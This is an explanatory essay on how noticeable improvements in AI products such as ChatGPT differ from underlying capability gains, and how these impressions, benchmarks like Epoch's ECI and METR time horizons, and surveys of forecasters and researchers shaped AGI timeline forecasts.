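# How visible jumps in AI products shape forecasts of AI progress

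## What is a visible jump, and how does it differ from a gain in capability?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, released to the public on 30 November 2022. A user types a request in ordinary language, and a language model (a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next) writes the reply. The service was free. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cited estimates of 100 million users by January 2023, while Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reported more than 30 million after two months, citing two people who knew the numbers. Even the lower count made it one of the fastest-growing software products in memory. To many of those users, AI seemed to have leapt ahead within weeks, and forecasts of later AI milestones began to change.

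A visible jump is a large improvement, over weeks or months, that ordinary users of an AI product notice without measuring anything. Capability is what a model can do when tested, whether or not a product makes it available or easy to use. Visible improvement and capability often rise together, but with ChatGPT they diverged, and OpenAI's own announcements show roughly by how much.

### What developers already had

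Before ChatGPT, OpenAI sold access to its models mainly through an API, which lets developers' software send text to a model and receive text back. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that the InstructGPT models had become the API's default models after more than a year in beta. InstructGPT was GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people write sample answers and rank the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and OpenAI then tunes the language model to produce answers that would rank well.

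OpenAI's raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, even though InstructGPT's extra training took less than 2% of the computation and data used in the original training. OpenAI described the extra training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users could reach only by wording their requests carefully.

ChatGPT was trained with the same method as InstructGPT, but with conversations added to the data. The launch page, OpenAI (2022), called it a "sibling" of InstructGPT and traced it to a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted to dialogue. Developers could already use closely related models. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated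 models* lists text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 among the GPT-3.5 models. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* dates news of text-davinci-003 to 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT's release. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Let's discuss our experiences transitioning from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003*, one developer was already worried about prompts that ran on the older model in a live product.

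The exact model behind ChatGPT was new, and it behaved differently from InstructGPT. OpenAI's launch page shows both answering a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT described his excitement, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. But the people who built ChatGPT thought the change was modest. John Schulman and Jan Leike of OpenAI told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*) that it was not fundamentally more capable than what came before, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman later told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that nobody at the company was very excited, partly because a much stronger model, GPT-4, had finished training before the launch.

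### Model, product and habit

At any release, the model can change, and so can the product around it (the interface, the tools the model can use, the price, and who gets access). What users do with the product can also change, including what they have learned to ask.

ChatGPT changed the product most, but a chat window alone would not have made it a success. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot some months earlier, and it flopped, according to Khaleej Times. Schulman told Manke that ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, that it may have just passed a threshold in how rarely it made things up, and that people then showed one another how to use it well. On this account, a little of the jump came from the model, more from the product, and some from habits that formed after the launch. This is one builder's impression, offered without measurements, but it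 fits the dates.

A model's price can also change without any obvious difference in what users see. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. For a company that runs a model thousands of times a day, a cut like that can make a previously impractical use routine, even if the answers are no better.

To measure the model's contribution, one has to hold the interface and the user's prompting skill fixed. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT by having raters compare its outputs with GPT-3's on the same prompts. Raters preferred InstructGPT even when OpenAI gave GPT-3 an extra line of text to nudge it towards following instructions. Ordinary users rarely see such a comparison, because they get the new model, the new interface and a friend's prompting advice in the same week.

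### How steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*²⁰.

| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Longest chain with at least even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 68 steps |

If an AI gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time, someone who tries the task still fails nearly two times in three, and probably concludes that AI cannot do it. At 99% per step, the task works about four times in five. The same small gain per step matters far more when reliability is already high: going from 90% to 91% adds 3 percentage points to the success rate of the whole task, and going from 98% to 99% adds 15. Over the same months, a user who asks only one-step questions sees a good tool become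 slightly better.

In real tasks, errors are rarely independent, and a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the table shows. The general pattern still holds as long as a task needs many things to go right.

A gain in capability can also go unnoticed by users whose tasks the old model already handled, which makes their impressions a poor guide to progress. Suppose the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%. Someone who asks 20 short questions a week used to get a bad answer about every five weeks and now gets one about once a year. Few people would notice that change, but on a task of 200 steps, the same gain raises the success rate from 13% to 82%.

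Tests have this weakness too. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay that models test scores statistically, gives the example of a hard mathematics test. A score of 50% estimates a model's overall capability to within about 0.75 points on the scale described next, but a score of 95% estimates it only to within about 4 points, because so few questions remain to separate a strong model from a very strong one.

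### Two measures of capability

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks for AI models. Once models do very well on one benchmark, someone writes a harder one, and the new scores are not comparable with the old. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that benchmark scores therefore can't be used to draw a long trend line. Two organisations have built measures that avoid this problem in different ways.

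The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and it combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

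Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, so a model gets a high ECI by scoring well on benchmarks where other capable models score poorly.

An ECI score means nothing in isolation, because Epoch AI set the scale by fixing two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only the gaps between models are meaningful, and a ten-point gap should mean as much at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Steady progress can also look sudden because the formula gives each benchmark its own slope. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score on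 WeirdML rises from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, it rises from 25% to 72%, so someone who follows only ARC-AGI will report a breakthrough.

The ECI is built from benchmark scores, so if developers train a model to do well on popular benchmarks, the index overstates what that model can do on other tasks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to picture, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It runs each AI model six times on each of the same tasks. Then it fits a curve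 that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The last column of the table above is a toy version of this measure, with steps in place of hours.

The gap between the two horizons depends on the steepness of the curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), where β is the steepness. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour if β is 1, but only 15 minutes if β is 0.5. That is a big difference for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. Commenters on an early-2026 essay, *METR Time Horizons*, noticed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to leap ahead at 50% but stayed close to the earlier trend at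 80%. This difference might be real, or it might come from the fitting. METR (2026) warns that the curve has too few parameters to estimate the two horizons separately, and that better results on very long tasks can pull the 80% figure down.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, and its success rate varies among tasks of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer.

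The measure's most serious limit for judging a single release is its imprecision. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Errors that large matter little to a trend over several years, in which horizons grew from seconds to hours, but they make it very hard to tell whether a new model is a jump or an ordinary step. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It extended the suite that November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The additions included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

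### Why the number of releases matters

A company can deliver the same gain in one large release or in several small ones. Suppose it raises a model's ECI from 140 to 150. On Epoch AI's curve for ARC-AGI, a single release would raise the expected score from 25% to 72%, while each of five releases of two ECI points would raise it by 9 or 10 percentage points.

A user who tries 20 tasks of about that difficulty each month would see successes rise from 5 to about 14 after the single large release, a change anyone would notice. A release in the middle of the series of small ones would raise successes from about 9 to about 11. Luck alone moves a monthly count like that by around two in either direction, so the user could not tell whether the model had improved. Someone who judges each small release separately could count five disappointments in a row, even though together they improved the model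 as much as the single large release did.

Small steps have become common. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added five OpenAI models to its chart: GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Before ChatGPT, developers using the API had also seen progress in stages, through GPT-3, InstructGPT and the two text-davinci models. Most of the public had used none of these, so they saw several years of progress in a single release.

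### Timelines, medians and the meaning of AGI

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years, and their median is the date by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone. Someone with a median of 2035 may still see a 10% chance that AI gets there by 2028 and a 10% chance that it takes until after 2070.

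A group's median forecast is the middle answer. If five people say 2029, 2031, 2036, 2050 and 2090, the median is 2036. If a new product impresses the most sceptical person enough to move her answer from 2090 to 2055, the median stays at 2036, although the average falls by seven years. If the middle person instead moves from 2036 to 2033, the median falls by three years even though the other four have not changed their minds. The median limits the effect of extreme answers, but it can also hide large changes of view among people far from the middle.

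Most of these forecasts predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, but forecasters disagree on what AGI is. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* defines it as AI that could replace most workers, "or at least most remote workers". These are two different milestones, and forecasters should give a later date for the first because it includes physical jobs such as nursing and plumbing. *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years to AGI but no formal definition. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents a measure of capability but names no score that would amount to AGI.

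This looseness has already led many readers to misread METR's 2025 paper. The paper projected that within five years AI might automate many software tasks that take a person a month, but these readers took it to predict AGI in that time. The November 2026 update showed the difference between the two claims. Performance on tasks that a computer can check kept improving, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. Two forecasters could agree on all these findings and still give dates for AGI many years apart, if one defines AGI as a superb programmer and the other as a system that can run a research group.

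## How do people turn a few months of experience into a forecast?

Two people can share a definition of AGI, use the same chatbot for the same three months, and still predict arrival dates decades apart. To get from experience to a date, each has to notice how much the tool has changed, guess what the change means for tasks they haven't tried, choose a rate of improvement, and extend that rate into the future. Researchers have studied each of these steps, mostly separately, and people make large mistakes at every one, some of which make the predicted date earlier and others later.

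### Noticing that something has changed

Programmers should be well placed to notice whether an AI tool helps them, since many use one all day on work they know. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to take part. The developers had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They listed 246 real jobs from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. When they could, they worked mainly in Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They logged their hours on each job and usually recorded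 their screens.

The outcome was the percentage change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. By their own logs, AI had increased their time by 19%. Economists who had read a detailed description of the trial also predicted a saving, of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

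With only 16 developers, the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could be small. But even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% speedup. These developers also knew their code unusually well, and Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the same slowdown for other programmers or later tools.

People notice a visible jump by comparing their impressions of the old tool and the new one. If they overrate every tool by about 40 percentage points, the errors cancel out and they judge the improvement correctly. But if they overrate impressive tools more than dull ones, they will see jumps that did not happen. The trial covered only one generation of tools, so it doesn't show which is true.

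METR tried again in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. If the 18% is roughly right, a developer who believed throughout that AI saved them a fifth of their time would have been badly wrong in the spring of 2025 and about right by the end of the year, without noticing the change.

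METR called these results unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but AI only two. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made their hours hard to count. METR concluded that developers were probably getting more help from AI than in early 2025, but that the data were only "very weak evidence" of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that recent models have produced "material acceleration". The detailed figures are better evidence that there was an acceleration than of how large it was.

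### What people notice when a model comes out

Few users log their hours, but many write about new releases. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums, dating from October 2022 to December 2025. They used a language model to identify which AI models each post mentioned and to label the writer's attitude as positive, neutral or negative. On 150 posts that three people also labelled, the model scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the majority. The researchers also sorted posts into 236 themes, such as "Pricing & Limits". For each release, they compared posts from equal periods before and after, using 46 days on each side for OpenAI's models.

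After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest shift of any theme in the data. Users complained less about the text model than about having to wait for the live voice conversation and camera input that OpenAI had demonstrated.

The reaction to GPT-5, in August 2025, was worse. Negative posts rose by 10.3 points and positive ones fell by 3.5. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and some users described this as losing a companion. Others reported that the new model disrupted how they wrote or coded, or gave worse answers. Many of these complaints died down after GPT-5.1, but new, narrower ones appeared.

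These reactions depended heavily on the product around the model. Claude 4 had the best reception in the data. Anthropic released it together with general access to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and negative posts fell by 10.5 points. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that many posters admired for its ability and price, had the worst. So many people tried to use it that the service kept failing, and negative posts rose by 16 points. Over the three years, negative posts about OpenAI grew from 27% to 46% of the total, even though its models improved enormously on tests.

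Posts like these can show when people started to pay attention and what pleased or annoyed them, but they are much weaker evidence about forecasts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured attitudes to a particular model, and a user who is furious about losing GPT-4o may still expect AGI by 2030. The people who post after a release may also not be the same people who posted before it. DeepSeek R1's count went from 119 posts to 2,253, so nearly all the "after" group was new. Reddit users are also probably keener and more technical than most people. To find out whether a bad release changes forecasts, a researcher would have to ask the same people before and after it when they expect AGI.

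### Generalising from the tasks tried

Nobody can test an AI model on everything, so users try a few things and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* In an online survey, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. Each person then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey did not name the models. It gathered 18,972 of these judgements, with questions from 79 sets of test tasks that ranged from law and mathematics to moral scenarios.

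Most of the time, people did not change their minds. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, gave them no reason to revise their view of the AI's ability at arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused the survey on pairs of questions that were likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when a revision would happen. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones, with an average predicted chance of revision of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If people treat new releases the same way, one embarrassing mistake could outweigh several successes.

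Vafa and colleagues then checked whether people's guesses would match the real abilities of eight models available by early 2024. They scored each guess with this formula:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the person's belief that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets how much mistakes matter. An α of 1 suits someone who uses AI whenever it is more likely right than wrong, while an α of 99 suits someone who insists on 99% confidence, as a doctor might. The researchers rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1.

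When mistakes mattered little, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569. At the 99% threshold it scored lowest, at 0.379, behind much weaker models such as Alpaca (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that capable models can give people false confidence. The last-place finish deserves some caution because the gap is tiny, the result rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs came from the researchers' predictive program. The paper's individual examples are more persuasive. After people saw Meta's Llama-2 solve a problem about household income, they became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

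Because of such mistakes, a better model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who understands the weaker model asks it ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. The same user assumes that the stronger model can do all mathematics, asks it ten questions on each of the three subjects, and gets wrong answers to the ten on single-variable calculus.

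All of this evidence comes from models that are now more than two years old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people to change their guesses as they learned where AI fails. The survey also covered what existing models could do, while a forecaster has to guess about models that do not exist yet.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, says in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that people who see an AI system perform a task immediately guess at its general competence, and that the guess is usually far too high. Brooks (2015), *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, explains this overgeneralisation by separating performance, which is doing a particular task well, from competence, the broader ability we expect of a person who does that task well. The two usually come together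 in people. Someone who can label a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy" can also point to the baby and knows where to hold a baby's bottle. The image software of 2014 could write the label but do neither of the other things.

The distinction between performance and competence is a good reason not to assume that an AI system has an ability no one has tested, but it does not show that AI systems will continue to lack that ability. Software has since become good at finding objects in photographs, which Brooks said in 2015 would take hard work for an unknown length of time. He also claims in the later essay that language models cannot reason at all. The distinction does not establish this much stronger claim.

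The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related objection about what he called the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes the fallacy as treating any improvement in a program, however small, as progress along a continuous path to full AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Climbing a taller tree would gain the monkey more height but could never get it to the moon.

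Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's later Watson system and OpenAI's GPT-3. She also quotes the 1960 prediction by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Dreyfus thought such forecasters had overlooked the obstacle of common sense. His objection would be much weaker if there were evidence of a continuous path, where gains in one kind of task came with gains in many others.

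### The reply: general-purpose models improve on many tasks together

General-purpose language models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as coding and mathematics.

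Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found the same pattern in newer models. He analyzed the scores of 96 model configurations (each is one model at one setting, such as high or low effort) on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and one combined score accounted for 79.4% of the variation. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps did not form a separate group.

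Some of this agreement arises because newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will tend to agree if the models on them span several years. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor, the common ability that the benchmarks seem to share. When he removed the effect of date, that factor's share of what the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to just under 60%. It was still the largest factor, but several factors together predicted a model's score on a missing benchmark slightly better than one did, at least with the best-fitting statistical methods.

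The effect of release date on scores matters little for a forecast over several years. If later models have been better at nearly everything, it is reasonable to expect models five years from now to be better at law as well as at code. But a user who finds that this month's model writes much better code cannot safely conclude that it is also much better at law, because differences between models released close together are more specific to particular tasks. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may rank models differently when they cover only a short period. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge, though possibly from very few models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, smaller pattern in the scores, typical of Anthropic's Claude models, of strong results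 on tasks in which the AI takes many steps by itself and weak results on vision and perhaps mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that the ECI, which gives each model one number, is a simplification for this reason.

So the reply works well against the comparison with Deep Blue but less well against Dreyfus, because benchmarks cover only tasks that someone has managed to write down and grade. A monkey's scores for climbing oaks, pines and palms would also rise together, but that wouldn't be evidence that it could reach the moon. The correlations do justify expecting progress on tasks similar to those already tested, which is much more than Brooks or Dreyfus would have granted the systems they first wrote about.

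### Choosing a rate

Suppose a user records the longest job she can hand to an AI tool without having to redo it. In January that job would take her 10 minutes to do herself, in March 14, and in May 20. The best straight line through these points adds 5 minutes every two months, but a curve that doubles every four months fits just as well.

| Date | Straight line | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
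| July, same year | 25 minutes | 28 minutes |
| May, one year on | 50 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| May, two years on | 1 hour 20 minutes | 21 hours 20 minutes |

In July the curve and the line are less than four minutes apart, and her notes are probably not accurate enough to tell which is right. But if she asks when the tool will manage a full eight-hour working day, the curve gives about 18 months after May and the line about 15 years. The line already fits her notes well, and if she had written down 15 minutes for March instead of 14, it would fit all three points exactly.

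People who extend a fast-growing series by intuition guess far too low, staying too close to a straight line. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to extend them. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give an answer below a tenth of the correct one. For the last figure in the table above, that would mean guessing less than about two hours when the curve gives 21. Neither special instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience of things that grow improved people's answers.

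Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend damping*, found that the direction of people's forecasting errors depends on the series. People forecast too little change when trends were steep, an effect known as damping, and too much when trends were shallow or already slowing down. This is hard to explain if people start from the latest point and fail to move far enough from it, because they would then always forecast too little change. Harvey and Reimers suggest that people have learned from the world around them how fast things usually grow, and pull their forecasts for each new series towards that rate.

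If the same is true of AI, people would underestimate progress when it is fast and expect too much when it is slow. This is a guess, because people in these experiments looked at a series of values, while an AI user mostly has memories of a few good or bad sessions.

### Continuing it

Many fast trends outside the laboratory do slow down, so damping may be reasonable there even though it looks like a mistake in experiments where the series is set to keep growing. Brooks makes this point about AI in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024), he warns that some trends that look exponential never were, and that real exponentials can collapse when they reach a physical limit or when there is no longer an economic reason to continue.

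Someone who expects AI progress to slow may therefore be making a sensible allowance for this, or may just underestimate exponential growth, and the forecast would be the same either way. If the user with the notes cautiously assumes a doubling every eight months from May onwards, her date for the eight-hour job moves from 18 months away to about three years away. Whether that is wise depends on what keeps the trend going, such as money, computing power and research ideas, and three data points contain no information about these.

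The latest news can also pull a forecast further than it should. The economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2018), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, built a model of this for lending markets. People in the model give too much weight to whatever outcomes the latest news has made more likely. In its simplest form:

forecast = E₁ + θ(E₁ − E₀)

E₀ is what the evidence supported before the news, E₁ is what it supports now, and θ is how strongly a person overreacts, with 0 meaning no overreaction.

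Suppose the evidence supports a gain of 10 ECI points over the next year, and then a strong release raises this to 12. With θ at 0.5, a forecaster predicts 13. If a weak release had lowered the figure to 8, she would have predicted 7. In the quiet months after the strong release, the news becomes old and E₀ rises to match E₁. Her forecast then falls from 13 to 12, which looks like a loss of confidence in AI even though nothing has gone wrong.

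A person can show both damping and this kind of overreaction. She may continue the long trend less steeply than she should, and so expect too little progress over ten years, but still adjust her forecast too much in response to the latest news. Her timeline would then be too long on average and would also move too much from month to month.

If AI forecasters behave like the people in this model, part of any change in their forecasts after a release should reverse on its own. Many timelines lengthened after GPT-5, which may have been partly because earlier excitement was fading and partly a reasonable response to GPT-5 itself. Separating the two would require a good estimate of what the evidence supported before and after the release, which users' impressions and posts can't provide.

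## How far did forecasts move after ChatGPT and GPT-4?

Around spring 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can predict future events, expected the first general AI system in mid-2057. A year later they expected it in October 2031, almost 26 years sooner. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in between, followed by GPT-4 in March 2023, but those two products may not account for the whole change. AI researchers also brought their forecasts forward, by one to 48 years depending on the question.

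### Two questions on Metaculus

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported the Metaculus dates and the conditions a single system must meet to count as general. The system must get through a two-hour conversation with someone trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a car from a demonstration or written instructions, show expertise in several fields, pass difficult intelligence tests and explain its own actions.

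Metaculus also has a question about when a weaker system will arrive, one that can do things a typical college graduate finds easy. For example, it must solve the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Forecasters moved the expected date almost 17 years earlier, from October 2042 to January 2026. The Decoder reports a change of about 25 years, which is right only when counting from early 2020, when the forecast was 2050.

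With a list of conditions like this, the date depends on the condition that takes longest to meet. ChatGPT and GPT-4 provided direct evidence about conversation and exams, but hardly any about assembling a car. A forecaster who moved the stronger date by decades because of them must have thought either that conversation was the hardest item on the list or that progress in language would soon carry over to robots. The second belief is the kind of generalisation that Brooks warned about.

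### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It ran its first survey in 2016, its second between June and August 2022 (a few months before ChatGPT's release), and its third in October 2023. Almost all the questions were the same in the first two, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the second and third surveys, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents.

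Each researcher answered one of two questions about the distant future. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

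Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reports the results of a fourth round in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts ran that round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026.

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
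| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the first question in 2022, one year earlier than Grace and colleagues do, so small differences between the rounds mean little. But the forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is far too much for such a discrepancy to explain. Among respondents who named a year for a given probability, the change was statistically significant for both questions (p = 0.0001 for the first and 0.0052 for the second).

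AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, but the 2023 respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. The low response rates are a bigger worry, at 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The 2024 sample also probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

By December 2024, the researchers' forecast date had moved another five years earlier, so the change clearly outlasted the first excitement about ChatGPT. If they had overreacted to exciting news in 2023, as lenders do in the model of Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, part of that year's shift should have reversed once the news was old. But more good models came out in 2024, so the lack of a reversal doesn't rule out an overreaction in 2023.

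### The effect of wording

In 2023, the researchers' date for machines automating every job was 69 years later than their date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet a job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) shows that the gap already existed in 2016, when researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away.

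Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all jobs, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs.

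Forecasts also depended heavily on the form of the question. AI Impacts asked half the researchers how likely high-level machine intelligence was within a given number of years, and asked the other half how many years it would take to reach a given probability. In 2023, the first group's answers put the 50% date 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. That 17-year gap was larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved during a period that included the releases of both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

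But a large change in the definition can have almost no effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machines only had to beat the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That should be much easier than beating everyone at everything. Yet *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the survey's 50% date as 2060, only a year earlier than in the 2016 survey. The comparison is loose because different people answered in a different year, but many researchers seem to have a rough date for "human-level AI" in mind and to adjust it little when the definition changes.

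For these reasons, I put little weight on any single date from these surveys. The change in dates between surveys is more trustworthy because AI Impacts used both forms of the question in both years, so any bias they cause should be similar each time.

### Why the most distant dates moved furthest

The researchers changed their forecasts for particular tasks much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or assembling a LEGO set from its instructions. On average, the date by which researchers gave a task a 50% chance of being feasible moved one year earlier. They gave earlier dates for 21 tasks and later dates for 11.

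If a typical task went from eight years away to seven, the same proportional change would bring high-level machine intelligence forward from 2060 to about 2055, but the researchers forecast 2047. They must have changed their minds about something besides the pace of progress on these tasks, perhaps how much work would remain once AI could do them.

Some of the difference comes from how AI Impacts calculates its dates. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them. It then averages everyone's curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. If the average curve is nearly flat around that point, a small rise in the probabilities researchers give makes that year much earlier.

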